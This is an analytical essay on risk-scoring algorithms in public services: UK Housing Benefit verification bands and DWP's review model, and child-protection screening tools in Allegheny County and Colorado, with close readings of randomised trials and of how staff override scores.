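DWP, the national benefits department, barred British benefit officers from lowering a claimant's risk band. The rule is in paragraph 13 of circular S11/2011, which set the terms of risk-based verification. The same paragraph let officers raise a band, but only in exceptional cases. Even experienced council officers with plenty of time and the whole file therefore could not correct a score that was too high.

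### Three bands of expected size

Before the scheme, everyone who claimed Housing Benefit had to show original documents, according to *Annex 2* (2020), a critique by the British privacy group medConfidential. Under the scheme, the proof required depended on the claimant's risk band. In Rochdale, for example, a low-risk claimant needed no documents to prove earnings, savings or childcare costs. A medium-risk claimant could send photocopies, and a high-risk claimant had to produce originals. In DWP's 2012 survey, 21 of the 30 councils using the scheme also visited high-risk claimants at home.

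The department expected about 55% of claims to be low risk, 25% medium and 20% high. These shares were not strict quotas, and medConfidential found that the high band could be as small as 13%. But if a council gets 10,000 claims and its supplier tunes the software to match the expected shares, about 2,000 claims will be in the high band however much fraud there is. The table shows the software's best possible result, in which every incorrect claim is in the high band.

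| Incorrect claims among 10,000 | Claims in the high band | Correct claims in the high band, at best |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,500 | 2,000 | 500 |

In an area where almost everyone claims correctly, a "high risk" claimant is only somewhat riskier than the neighbours. The label is a reasonable way to decide which homes officers visit, since they can't visit them all, but it misleads an officer who takes it to mean the claimant is probably cheating. medConfidential also pointed out that any software producing the expected proportions could appear to be working correctly.

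DWP reminded councils in *HB Bulletin G1/2016* (2016) that the scheme should be "cost neutral", so they had to use the time saved on low-risk claims to check riskier ones, not to save money on staff. medConfidential cites a council table in which 75% of the checking effort went to the high band and 25% to the medium band. If the high band holds 20% of claims, each of those claims gets 3.75 times (75/20) the effort it would get if the council checked all claims equally, while a medium-risk claim gets the same effort as under equal checking. The high band was therefore much more burdensome than the old routine, and a wrong score put an honest claimant through checks that no council could have afforded to apply to everybody.

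Councils could fairly reply that most claimants had less to do. Cherwell District Council's *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2025), a report to councillors in Oxfordshire, rejects the alternative of treating every claimant as high risk because it would burden claimants and staff and slow payments, which matters to someone waiting for rent money. This is a good argument for lighter checks on low-risk claims, but it doesn't explain why an officer who can see that a high-risk rating is wrong should still have to act on it.

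### Corrections in one direction

A 2017 Buckinghamshire policy quoted by medConfidential shows how one council applied the rule. Assessment officers could not downgrade a case "at any time". They could upgrade one if a team leader or senior officer approved, for reasons such as previous fraud, late reporting of a change in circumstances, or doubt about what the claimant had said.

Suppose officers look through the 10,000 claims and judge that 300 high-risk ones are plainly in order and 100 lower-risk ones are suspicious. If they could act on both judgements, the high-risk band would shrink from 2,000 claims to 1,800. Under the department's rule they can act only on the second, so the band grows to 2,100. Their knowledge can reduce the number of incorrect claims that are missed, but not the number of honest people who face the heaviest checks.

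The rule also left councils with no list of the high ratings that staff thought were wrong, because an officer who disagreed with one had no decision to record. Anyone who later examined the overrides would have found only cases in which staff thought the software had rated the risk too low.

The rule addresses a sensible worry that a busy officer could clear a backlog by marking awkward claims low risk, or could do a favour for a friend. But a council could deal with both by requiring a written reason and a team leader's approval for a downgrade, as the Buckinghamshire policy already did for upgrades. Prejudice is a danger with upgrades instead, since an officer who distrusted a certain kind of claimant could propose more checks.

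Councils had a financial reason to follow the rule. They pay out Housing Benefit and reclaim most of it from central government as a subsidy. Each council that joined the scheme had to adopt a written policy listing the evidence required for each band, and departing from that policy could cost it subsidy. An officer who accepted a photocopy from an obviously honest high-risk claimant therefore risked losing the council money. Councils also could not fix a bad policy quickly. Cherwell's report says that the council follows DWP guidance and makes no changes during the year, because they would complicate the audit.

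The department also told councils to keep their policies from the public, because the contents were sensitive. There was a case for keeping the variables secret, since a dishonest claimant who knew which answers lowered the score could give those answers. The case for hiding the bands was weaker. medConfidential showed that claimants could usually work out their own band from the documents the council demanded, and several councils published their policies anyway. But claimants could not find out why they were in that band, which they would have needed to know to point out a mistake.

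medConfidential argued that the lack of discretion and of any appeal against the band made the scheme a breach of the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. This is plausible for someone whose rent money arrived weeks late, but weaker for someone who only had to find a payslip. Officers still decided whether the claimant was entitled to the benefit, and the score settled only how hard it would be to prove it.

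### The safeguards in the circular

The circular provided for random "blind" cases to test the software, and for councils to monitor results every month. If the high-risk claims did not contain more fraud and error than the others, the council was to review its risk profile. A council that used these system-wide checks well could have found out that its software was poor, even though its officers could not correct individual scores.

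The comparison between bands is much less informative than it looks, because officers search hardest where the score is highest. With a useless score, 10% of claims might be incorrect in every band. Officers could then find nine in ten of the errors in the high band, where they check original documents and visit homes, six in ten in the medium band and three in ten in the low band.

| Band | Claims | Incorrect claims | Errors found | Errors found as a share of claims |
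|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 2,000 | 200 | 180 | 9% |
| Medium | 2,500 | 250 | 150 | 6% |
| Low | 5,500 | 550 | 165 | 3% |

The council would see errors rise with risk and conclude that the software worked. The blind cases could show whether it did, provided that staff checked them as thoroughly as high-risk claims. If officers fully checked 100 random low-risk claims under the useless score, they would find about nine errors. With a good score that left errors in only 2% of low-risk claims, they would find about two. A small council that checked only 27 would expect two or three errors in the first case and one or none in the second, which is weak evidence. Small councils would have had to pool their results, and medConfidential proposed that somebody do this nationally to look for discrimination as well.

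Some councils ran blind samples, according to medConfidential, but mainly to check whether the software was putting people in roughly the right band. It found none that systematically monitored the effects on different groups. Cherwell undertakes to monitor the share of claims in each band every month, along with the fraud and error found there. But the report to councillors proposing the policy's renewal for 2025/26 gives neither figure, only the department's expected shares, so councillors could not have told from it whether the software was any good.

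The 2012 survey is weak evidence that it was. It recorded managers' impressions from the scheme's first year. Of the 30 councils using the scheme, 25 were satisfied with their approach and 16 thought it had reduced fraud and error, but another 12 thought it was too early to tell. One of the four dissatisfied councils complained that it did not know what profile the company used to identify risk.

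### What North Tyneside could not explain

North Tyneside Council, in north-east England, examined the scheme more closely. It had introduced the scheme in 2015 with software from Coactiva, now owned by the credit reference agency TransUnion. In 2019 a paper for the council's cabinet, its executive committee, described how the scheme had worked. The supplier gave no reasons for its ratings. Staff could not explain most of the high ratings, and the council paid those claims after a delay.

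An officer could only collect the full set of evidence and see whether anything turned up. When nothing did, the claimant had lost time and the officer had learned nothing that would help with the next claim. Even if North Tyneside's staff had been allowed to lower a rating, they would have struggled to know when to.

The paper also records, however, that processing became faster, with the average time falling from 32 days to 24. The score may have contributed, since lighter checks on low-risk claims free up staff. But the council also had fewer claims to process, which would have shortened the queue even without the software. The average can also fall while people in the high-risk band wait longer. For example, if 80% of claims sped up from 32 days to 20 and the other 20% slowed to 40, the average would be 24.

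The council said it stopped in September 2019 partly because claims had fallen and partly because it now had much better access to the department's own data. An officer who can look up a claimant's wages or benefits directly has less need to guess from other people's records who is likely to have misreported them.

Manchester City Council had stopped using the scheme in March 2019 after examining it in its annual audit, saving £14,000 a year. In Nottinghamshire, Gedling Borough Council cancelled its policy after the supplier confirmed in writing that it planned to end the service on 1 October 2021. Gedling's officers went back to assessing risk case by case.

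### What councils knew about the models

Councils had little choice but to trust their suppliers. According to medConfidential, no council could see how the commercial software worked, and the department did not share the models from its own two years of research. Some councils still made confident statements about discrimination. In its 2018 policy, Ealing treated the effect on protected groups as neutral merely because it scored every applicant. In a 2019 legal opinion that medConfidential quotes, the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters called the equality assessments they had seen "very superficial".

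In 2013, Harrow council in north-west London accepted that nobody could know in advance which groups would fall into which risk band, but asserted that no protected group would be disproportionately affected. By 2020 it had seen from the results that claims from people in supported and temporary accommodation were so complex that they were normally rated medium or high risk. These claimants, many of them presumably in difficult circumstances, did not benefit from lighter checks. Harrow proposed to drop the scheme from April 2020.

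Xantura's model is the commercial model with the most detailed information available. The company claimed to use around 50 variables. Besides those already mentioned, Big Brother Watch lists whether claimants have a partner, how much sick pay they have received, and the type of neighbourhood they live in. The neighbourhood types came from the Office for National Statistics, and one of them, "Ethnicity Central", describes areas with many young adults and people from non-white ethnic groups. Since the weights are secret, nobody outside the company can tell whether living in such an area raised or lowered a claimant's score, but the variable could act as a stand-in for ethnicity.

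Xantura also sent councils sketches of the typical claimant in each band, which Big Brother Watch obtained through freedom of information requests.

| Band | Typical claimant in Xantura's sketches |
|---|---|
| Low | Single man under 25, not working, little money saved |
| Medium | Couple aged 45 to 64 with children up to the age of 10 |
| High | Couple aged 35 to 54, not working or working part-time, some "other" income, often a previous claim |

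A likely explanation is that the model was measuring how complicated people's finances are. A couple with part-time work and another source of income has something to report nearly every month, while a single man with no wages or savings has almost nothing to report and so little to get wrong. If so, the high band would contain many people who make honest mistakes, and a phone call explaining the rules might prevent more errors than a home visit. Young people tended to get low scores here, whereas in Rotterdam being young raised a person's score. Each model learned what its own authority's past cases had in common, and neither result is much evidence of whether young people are honest.

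Councils' statements about protected characteristics also differ. Medway stated in 2017 that its model took none of them into account. Cherwell's report says that age is the only one its model uses, and argues that equality law allows this for preventing fraud. Xantura's list includes age and gender. All three statements could be true, since the councils may have bought different products, but a council that cannot inspect its model can only repeat what its supplier has told it.

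TransUnion kept a "national claimant register" to compare risk checks across councils. According to Big Brother Watch, this meant that a person who applied for help with rent in one town could stay in a private company's database for years.

Cherwell has used the scheme since November 2017. Its policy for 2023–24 still banned staff from lowering a band, more than a decade after the department wrote that rule. The council described its changes for 2025–26 as minor, with no effect on the substance. Councillors approved that version on 19 March 2025, according to Open Council Network's *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2025). Because the scheme is voluntary, Cherwell could leave it at any annual review.

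### A national model that chooses whom to review

Councils have no such choice about the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative. The department runs the model itself and applies it to people who already receive the benefit. The model estimates the probability that a claimant's circumstances have changed, such as through a pay rise or a new partner, without the council knowing. DWP's *A5/2020* (2020) describes the procedure.

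1. Each month the department scores every Housing Benefit claim and sends each council a ranked list of its own claims.
2. It marks the 400,000 highest scores in the country.
3. The council carries out a full case review of the marked claims over the year, in which claimants must supply all their details and evidence again.
4. The council recalculates the award and reports the result to the department.

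The department told councils to use its score instead of their own risk indicators. If a council had fully reviewed a claim in the previous 12 months, it could decide that another review was not worthwhile, but it then had to move on to the next highest score. An officer who knew that the circumstances of a claimant marked for review hadn't changed in years therefore had no general power to leave that person alone. The officer did decide what happened to the award after the review, and could use payslips and bank statements that the model did not have.

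The department first made the reviews mandatory from April 2020. DWP's *A9/2020* (2020) relaunched the scheme that August, and Big Brother Watch says participation became compulsory in 2022. In both circulars, the department justified the reviews by citing the 16-council pilot described earlier, in which 64% of high-risk reviews changed the award, compared with 22% of medium-risk ones.

Live results were much worse. Big Brother Watch obtained three years of data and found that only 34% of full case reviews led to a change, so about two-thirds of the flagged claims were already correct. Almost 380,000 people went through a review although they were receiving the right amount. The two figures imply roughly 575,000 reviews in total.

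Big Brother Watch calculated that there were about 200,000 more unnecessary reviews than expected from the pilot. However, it gives the pilot's success rate as 68%, and with the department's figure of 64% the excess is nearer 170,000. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) puts spending on pointless checks at about £4.4 million. The department paid councils £21.43 per review, so this sum seems to cover only the 200,000 excess reviews. At the same rate, all 380,000 unnecessary reviews would have cost about £8.1 million.

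Nobody has established why the model did so much worse in use. The national quota of 400,000 may have reached too far down the ranking. If the pilot's success rates of 64% and 22% still held, an overall rate of 34% would mean that fewer than three in ten reviews concerned people as risky as the pilot's high-risk group. Councils may also have corrected many of the worst errors in the first year, leaving fewer to find. If the quota stays the same while people move to Universal Credit, which is replacing Housing Benefit for most people of working age, it will become harder to fill with incorrect claims. Big Brother Watch counted more than two million Housing Benefit recipients, so the quota covered roughly the top sixth. If the total fell to 1.6 million, the same quota would cover a quarter.

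### The department's case

DWP defends the reviews by saying that they help councils pay the right amount to the right person at the right time, and that checking high scores gives the best return on the money. The first argument is fair, because claimants may have to repay overpayments, and finding one early can spare a family a larger bill. A success rate of 34% may also be considerably better than councils would get by reviewing claims at random, although nobody can be sure without a random sample for comparison.

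The reviews could make financial sense for the Treasury. At £21.43 per review, each changed award cost about £33 in the pilot and £63 in live use. If a typical correction saved £10 a week, even the higher cost would be recovered in less than seven weeks. The £21.43 pays for 57 minutes of council work, including debt collection and appeals. It does not cover the hours claimants spend gathering documents or the worry of a letter that puts their rent at risk. Those burdens fall mostly on the two-thirds whose awards were right.

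The department also has evidence that a simpler method can do better, at least for one group. In 2019, 365 councils agreed to review 72,000 self-employed claimants whose declared earnings had not changed for over a year, and 75% of those reviews changed the award. That was a higher rate than in the model's pilot, and the officer knew from the rule exactly what to ask about. But self-employed incomes rise and fall, so errors were easy to find in this group, and the rule would be useless for a pensioner on a fixed income.

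The department judges councils with a headline accuracy indicator, which compares the value of the benefit reductions a council makes with the value the model predicts. This is a less attractive part of the scheme, because a council gets no credit on the indicator for finding a claimant who is owed more. The department does, however, send councils some data matches that point to possible underpayments.

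Big Brother Watch found that working-age men were affected most by the reviews in the councils with the most claimants. The model uses age and gender, but the department did not think the model could affect particular groups disproportionately. Big Brother Watch concedes that these men may be at higher risk of an incorrect award. Settling the question would require each group's success rate as well as the number of reviews. Big Brother Watch reported after the July 2024 general election that the reviews were still compulsory.

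### A family in Wandsworth

If a claimant misses the deadline for a review, usually one month, the council can suspend and then cancel the benefit. Thousands of people have lost payments this way, according to Big Brother Watch. Some will have moved, fallen ill or received the letter late, though others may have had something to hide. If councils record these cancellations as changed awards, the model will appear to have succeeded in some cases where the claimant was entitled to the money.

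Smulian, in *Council agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit after unlawful termination*, describes the case of a single mother of three living in temporary accommodation in the London borough of Wandsworth. The council asked her for proof of income and more than a year of Universal Credit calculations. When she did not provide them, it ended her Housing Benefit in 2021, and she built up more than £20,000 of rent arrears.

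She should not have had to send the documents, because Universal Credit claimants in her position qualify automatically for full Housing Benefit and she had already shown that she received Universal Credit. Her lawyers argued that the council could not demand information it did not reasonably need, or second-guess the department's decision without strong evidence of fraud. Wandsworth conceded after it received draft grounds for a judicial review, and paid her more than £19,000.

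Her barrister, Jeremy Ogilvie-Harris, suspected that the department's model had prompted the review, but nobody has confirmed this. Wandsworth called the case an administrative error. Whatever started the review, the error was the council's, because her file already contained the fact that settled her entitlement. The council acted on that fact only after a legal aid lawyer pressed it to.

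## Child-protection screening: staff who could disagree with the score

Call screeners in Allegheny County can disagree with a risk score in either direction, and so can caseworkers who use similar tools in other American counties. British benefit officers, by contrast, could raise a claimant's risk band but never lower it. Researchers have studied the American staff unusually closely. They have run three randomised trials, made use of a software fault that displayed wrong scores, and transcribed meetings in which caseworkers disputed the scores.

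### From a phone call to a decision in Allegheny County

Rittenhouse and colleagues explain that state staff first sort each report of possible maltreatment by type. If a report alleges abuse as Pennsylvania law defines it, the county must investigate, whatever the tool predicts. Most reports, about 85% in their data, allege neglect or a risk of harm, such as a parent's drug use or a child's truancy. The county can choose whether to investigate these reports, and investigated 44% of them between 2010 and 2019.

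For each of these reports, a call screener reads what the caller said, looks up the family in the county's records, including earlier reports, foster placements and arrests, and then runs the tool. The tool uses only records that the screener could open, but these contain hundreds of data fields, and a screener may not have time to read them all or know how much each should count. Before August 2016, the county expected screeners to review these records but could not check whether they had.

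What the screener sees next depends on the score and the children's ages.

| Score and ages | What the screener sees | Default | To depart from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with a child aged up to 16 | "High Risk Protocol", no number | Investigate | A supervisor must explicitly approve |
| 1 to 10, with no child under 12 | "Low Risk Protocol", no number | Set the report aside | No special approval |
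| Any other combination | The number | None | Not applicable |

The county has changed the limits over time, and the low-risk protocol covered only 4% of reports at first. In every case the screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor makes the final decision. The investigators who visit families work in other offices and do not see the score.

Staff may therefore depart from the score in either direction, but overriding a high score is harder. A screener can send an investigator to a low-scoring family without special approval, but needs a supervisor's agreement not to investigate a high-scoring one. There is a good case for this, since a child the county misses may die. The drawback is that false positives are hardest to correct among the highest-scoring families. Hiding the number makes correction harder still, because a screener arguing against an investigation cannot tell whether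 the score was 18 or 20.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. The main fault was in the live database queries, which sometimes returned zero when the true figure was higher. For example, the model might have treated a family with six earlier reports as having none. The county's disclosure of the fault gave Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova a rare chance to examine, in the later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, what staff do with wrong scores in real cases.

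They compared the score shown on the screen with a recalculated one. Suppose two families were shown with a score of 12, but one should have scored 17. Screeners who relied only on the displayed score would be equally likely to investigate either family, while screeners who also used their own judgement would be more likely to investigate the one that should have scored 17.

Once screeners had the tool, their decisions began to match the scores more closely, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and they appropriately overrode the tool in most of those cases. They did especially well when the score was too low. The researchers found a slight tendency to go along with wrong scores when setting the report aside required a supervisor's approval, which harmed families the tool had wrongly rated as high risk.

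The screeners probably succeeded because they had already read the records and heard about the call. Someone who has just counted six earlier reports has grounds to doubt a low score. This fits the view that reviewers need information of their own, although here the tool should have used some of the same information.

The study does not show that anyone noticed the fault. Screeners who relied mainly on the records and the call would tend to agree with the correct score without suspecting that the displayed one was wrong. This makes little difference to the child, but it matters for oversight because staff can report a fault only if they suspect one. Many of the errors were also mild, so the study provides less evidence about how staff would respond to a severely wrong score. The benchmark was the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction.

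Officials elsewhere have been misled by some errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing arithmetical and other human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

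The best evidence on whether children benefit comes from a trial by Grimon and Mills, which ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The tool resembled Allegheny's and predicted a child's risk of removal from home within two years, but the county set no default decision for any score.

Teams of about five caseworkers met each weekday morning to review new reports. Someone read each report aloud, someone looked up the score, and the team discussed the report until they agreed. Staff knew what kinds of records the tool used but got no explanation for individual scores. They did not have to consult the tool, though their notes include a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

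The software randomly assigned each household to have its score shown or hidden, and the household kept that status if someone reported it again. The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records, which caseworkers do not create.

| Hospital outcome | Visits per 100 children, score hidden | Change with score shown | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Urgent admissions | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
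| Injuries | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. None of the six results is individually significant by that standard. The fall in injuries amounts to between three and four fewer visits per 100 children, and the 90% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 2% to about 39%.

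An index combining the six outcomes into a single measure of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The drop is larger than it sounds, because even children who entered foster care during the trial scored only 0.46 higher on the index than other children. The researchers had registered the six outcomes before the trial, but not the method of combining them. Other methods gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.10, so the choice of method did not create the result, but it did determine whether the result was significant at the usual 0.05 level.

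Most of the benefit seems to have gone to the few children who were worst off. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index was 1.5% when the score was hidden and about 0.6% when it was shown, a difference of roughly 20 children. Half of the children in that group had an urgent hospital visit at least about every three months. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, which is a reason for caution despite its low p-value of 0.004.

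Two checks were reassuring. The total number of hospital visits barely changed, so families had not simply started avoiding hospitals. For 11% of the children assigned to have a score shown, the score was temporarily unavailable when staff tried to look it up, and these children did no better than those whose scores were hidden.

The trial also suffered from coding errors by the partner that ran the randomisation. These overwrote the status of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded, and moved another 80 from the hidden group to the shown group. Under the extreme assumption that those 80 suffered no harm, the p-value for the index would rise to 0.10. Overall, the trial provides decent evidence that the tool reduced harm but a poor estimate of the size of the reduction.

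When teams could see the score, they did not investigate more families overall or more of the highest-scoring families. The trial was too small to show whether the tool changed the number of removals, and it found no significant change in repeat reports.

The results on inequality are weaker than earlier accounts suggested. The gaps in harm between Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children and their counterparts shrank by an estimated 55% to 82%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier drafts of the paper reported a highly significant joint result for the four gaps, but the authors later traced it to a software command that mishandled their variables. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) came out before that correction and marks the trial's reduction in hospital disparities as significant.

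In the trial's main regression, low-scoring Black children were about 43 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children when teams could not see the scores. When teams could see them, nearly all of that gap disappeared. But the sample included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. The preregistered version of the test, which used the full scale from 1 to 20, did not give a significant result.

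### Caseworkers talking about the score

Douglas County, a second Colorado county, let researchers record its meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county, which had only recently introduced the tool, randomly assigned some teams to see the score and told them to look it up after they had discussed the report and reached an initial view.

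When the score agreed with the team's view, the caseworkers noted this and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. The caseworkers found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed what share of children with each score later entered foster care, which could have helped them interpret a 12, but the teams discussed only the score.

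When a score conflicted with the team's judgment, caseworkers usually explained why they thought the tool was wrong. Some of their reasons were good. The tool did not use the current report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been hurt, or that a divorce had set off a parent's drinking. It could also count old allegations against a biological parent even if the child did not stay overnight with that parent.

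Other reasons were guesses about how the tool worked. Caseworkers assumed a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although this tool did not use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials or did not understand what the scores meant. A team can therefore reject a correct score for a reason that sounds expert but is false. Better training could prevent some of these mistakes, as could a short list of the records that raised each score.

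The researchers found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision, both times towards more intervention. In one, the team had planned to set aside an allegation of physical abuse, but looked again at some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, which alleged sexual abuse, the team decided after seeing a score of 20 that somebody should talk to the family. In a third discussion, caseworkers who had decided to set a report aside worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score". Staff may therefore expect to answer for ignoring a high score even where no rule requires approval to do so.

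Eiermann and colleagues also tested statistically whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no association. With so few reports, however, the margin of error was wide. A score ten points higher could still have raised the odds of an investigation by almost 80% or lowered them by more than 60%. The transcripts are better evidence, since they show caseworkers seeing a score and keeping their decision. But staff knew that researchers were recording them and may have taken more care than usual to give reasons.

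Earlier research had relied on what staff remembered. Cheng and colleagues, for example, interviewed Allegheny's screeners about past decisions. Eiermann and colleagues cite that work as an example of staff who accept scoring in principle but regard the tool as experimental and use their own knowledge to compensate for its flaws. The staff at the Douglas County meetings fit this description. None of them tried to sabotage the tool or described it as a threat to their profession.

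The recordings were part of a larger randomised trial in Douglas County by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman. According to Eiermann and colleagues, staff with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. Grimon and Mills report that these staff also had slightly shorter discussions, but that the trial was too small to detect effects on what later happened to children. The pandemic had disrupted the trial, and the two groups were hard to keep apart because it randomised teams each day instead of families, so the same family's score could be hidden in March and shown in April.

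A fourth study also found small effects. In a large county in the western United States, a technical limitation meant teams could see scores in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this to study about 130,000 records, each covering one child in one report. They conclude that teams with the score investigated slightly fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a less intrusive kind of investigation, though one passage describes an increase for low-risk reports instead. The effects faded after the first months.

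This comparison is much weaker than a randomised one. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although their reports had the same average risk score. The researchers lacked reliable labels for morning and afternoon meetings from before then, so they could not properly check whether the difference already existed.

### How children could do better if staff barely followed the score

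It is hard to see how the tool could have kept children out of hospital if staff ignore middling scores and explain away surprising ones.

Grimon and Mills answer that staff made better choices with the tool, even though they did not choose by score. Suppose a team investigates 30 of every 100 children, and 20 of the 100 are in real danger. The team's 30 include 10 of those 20 without the tool and 13 with it. The team still investigates 30 children, and their average score may stay the same, because the team picked up signs of danger, such as a new partner or a bruise, that are not in the tool's data.

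The trial offers some evidence that this happened. When staff could see scores, the children they screened out later suffered less harm, by 0.06 standard deviations. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when staff could not see scores. The second result is particularly useful because it comes from different records and concerns injuries that existed before the visit.

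Grimon and Mills suggest that the score, though based on old records, helped staff notice new dangers by saving them effort. About 70% of the children had a family history with the agency, and the score summed it up in one number, so the team could spend its time asking what had changed. The meeting notes partly support this. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings or custody (63% versus 59%) and more often used words about time, such as "new" and "prior" (69% versus 65%). The benefits were also concentrated in complex cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

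These changes in word use are small. When the researchers trained software to guess from the notes' topics whether a team had seen the score, its AUC was about 0.55, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The explanation also requires investigations to be very effective. Staff did not investigate about 70% of the children, and those children had 0.06 standard deviations less harm when staff had the tool. Randomisation had made the two groups alike, so the more endangered children must have moved into the 30% whom staff investigated. Without help, that 30% would have been about 0.14 standard deviations worse off (0.06 × 70/30) than the children investigated without the tool. The overall results imply that they ended up no worse, so the investigations must have cancelled out the entire difference. A visit that stops severe abuse could do that, but it would be a large effect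 for visits in general, and the estimates are too imprecise to show whether it happened.

Another test in the paper is less persuasive than it looks. The researchers drew 1,000 random groups of children and found that harm fell most in groups where staff had improved most at choosing whom to set aside. An improvement of one standard deviation was associated with a fall of 0.72 in overall harm. But the children set aside make up about 70% of the sample, so if those in one group happen to be one standard deviation healthier, the group's average improves by about 0.7 through arithmetic alone.

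Another possibility is that the score itself hardly mattered, and that looking anything up reminded staff to think about the family's history. Grimon and Mills admit they cannot rule this out. Data on children whose scores were temporarily unavailable provide some evidence against it, but there were too few of these children to be conclusive. If a reminder is what helped, a printed card with the question "What has changed since the last report?" might work as well for much less money than the tool, which cost about $280,000 over two years.

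The transcripts and the trial conflict less than they seem to, partly because a tool that is useless in nearly every meeting could still prevent serious harm if the few decisions it changes involve the children in the greatest danger. The trial's most dramatic result, the fall in extreme harm, involved about one child in 110. In Douglas County, the score changed two decisions out of at most 207.

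The two counties also showed the score at different points. In the trial county, the team saw it after hearing the report but before the discussion, so it could influence what people talked about. In Douglas County, the team saw it after reaching a view, so it could only confirm or challenge that view. Neither trial compared the two arrangements, but if the score is useful mainly for directing the discussion, the earlier suggestion that staff record a preliminary decision before seeing it may make it less useful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that research on asking people to decide first has had mixed results.

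### Where scores did change decisions

Allegheny's staff shifted their decisions toward the scores much more than Colorado's did. Allegheny County reports that after the tool arrived, screeners investigated low-risk children less often and high-risk children substantially more often, while the overall investigation rate rose by only two percentage points. The most obvious difference between the two places is Allegheny's high-risk protocol, which sets a default that only a supervisor can reverse. That is likely to change more decisions than a score that staff may ignore.

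It is doubtful that Colorado would have gained from such a default. Grimon and Mills looked at children who scored 20 but whom teams had chosen not to investigate. These children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams could not see the scores, but only about 0.1 above it when they could. A rule requiring an investigation might therefore have caught some serious cases when scores were hidden, but staff who could see the score were apparently already picking out most of the high-scoring children who needed a visit. The difference between the two figures falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

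The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made an assumption that favored the tool: no child would be harmed by losing an investigation that staff had ordered. Even so, for realistic effects of an investigation, staff using the tool did slightly better than the score alone, though the difference was within the margin of error. Using the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. The results support keeping staff in charge mainly because staff did about as well as the score alone did under favorable assumptions, and investigated fewer Hispanic and low-income families.

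In Northampton County, another American county, supervisors saw scores at a later stage, when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation there of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors could see the score, children with the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care and to receive services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the study found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

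Staff here did respond to the highest scores, which were also the ones the Douglas County caseworkers paid most attention to. Baron and colleagues conclude that algorithms can improve targeting while leaving people their discretion.

That conclusion depends on whether the additional placements were good for the children. Fewer later reports are weak evidence of this, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom neighbours and teachers might report. Suppose 50 of 100 high-scoring children would be the subject of another report if they all stayed at home. If the score leads the county to place 10 more of them, and nobody reports children in foster care, the number falls to about 45 even if all 10 would have been safe at home. Hospital records, such as those in the Colorado trial, would be a better test, particularly if they also covered the children's mental health.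 The additional services may also have reduced reports by helping families, for example by treating a parent's addiction.

Researchers have counted opposite results as good, so an increase in placements can't in itself be a sign of success. In Northampton, the score increased placements among the highest-risk children. Allegheny's evaluation reported a fall in removals after an investigation as a sign of better screening decisions. Either change could be an improvement, depending on which children the county removed and what happened to them afterwards.

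Allegheny's own figures on safety are encouraging but uncertain. Repeat reports fell for every group except the highest-risk children, while they rose among the abuse cases that the tool could not affect. After the tool arrived, the county also opened cases for 20% fewer of the children it investigated for neglect. Other policy changes probably explain nearly all of that drop, rather than families needing less help, because the drop among abuse cases was 18%.

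### Links to the tools' developers

A small group of people built most of these tools and took part in much of the research on them. Rhema Vaithianathan led the team that developed the tools in Allegheny and the Colorado trial county, and she co-wrote both the Allegheny study of racial gaps and the study of morning and afternoon meetings. Alexandra Chouldechova, who co-wrote the faulty-score study, had published with the developers on children's hospital records. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool they tested, but Vaithianathan's centre randomised the trial and supplied the scores. Their trial is part of a research programme she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who also helped design the Allegheny tool.

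These links are a reason to look hard at choices the researchers made after seeing the data, such as how to combine the hospital outcomes, but not a good reason to dismiss the results. The Colorado trial had a public plan, and the data on its main outcomes came from a hospital association. The researchers also corrected an error that had made the tool look better. Vaithianathan also published a study of morning and afternoon meetings even though the effects it found were small and did not last.

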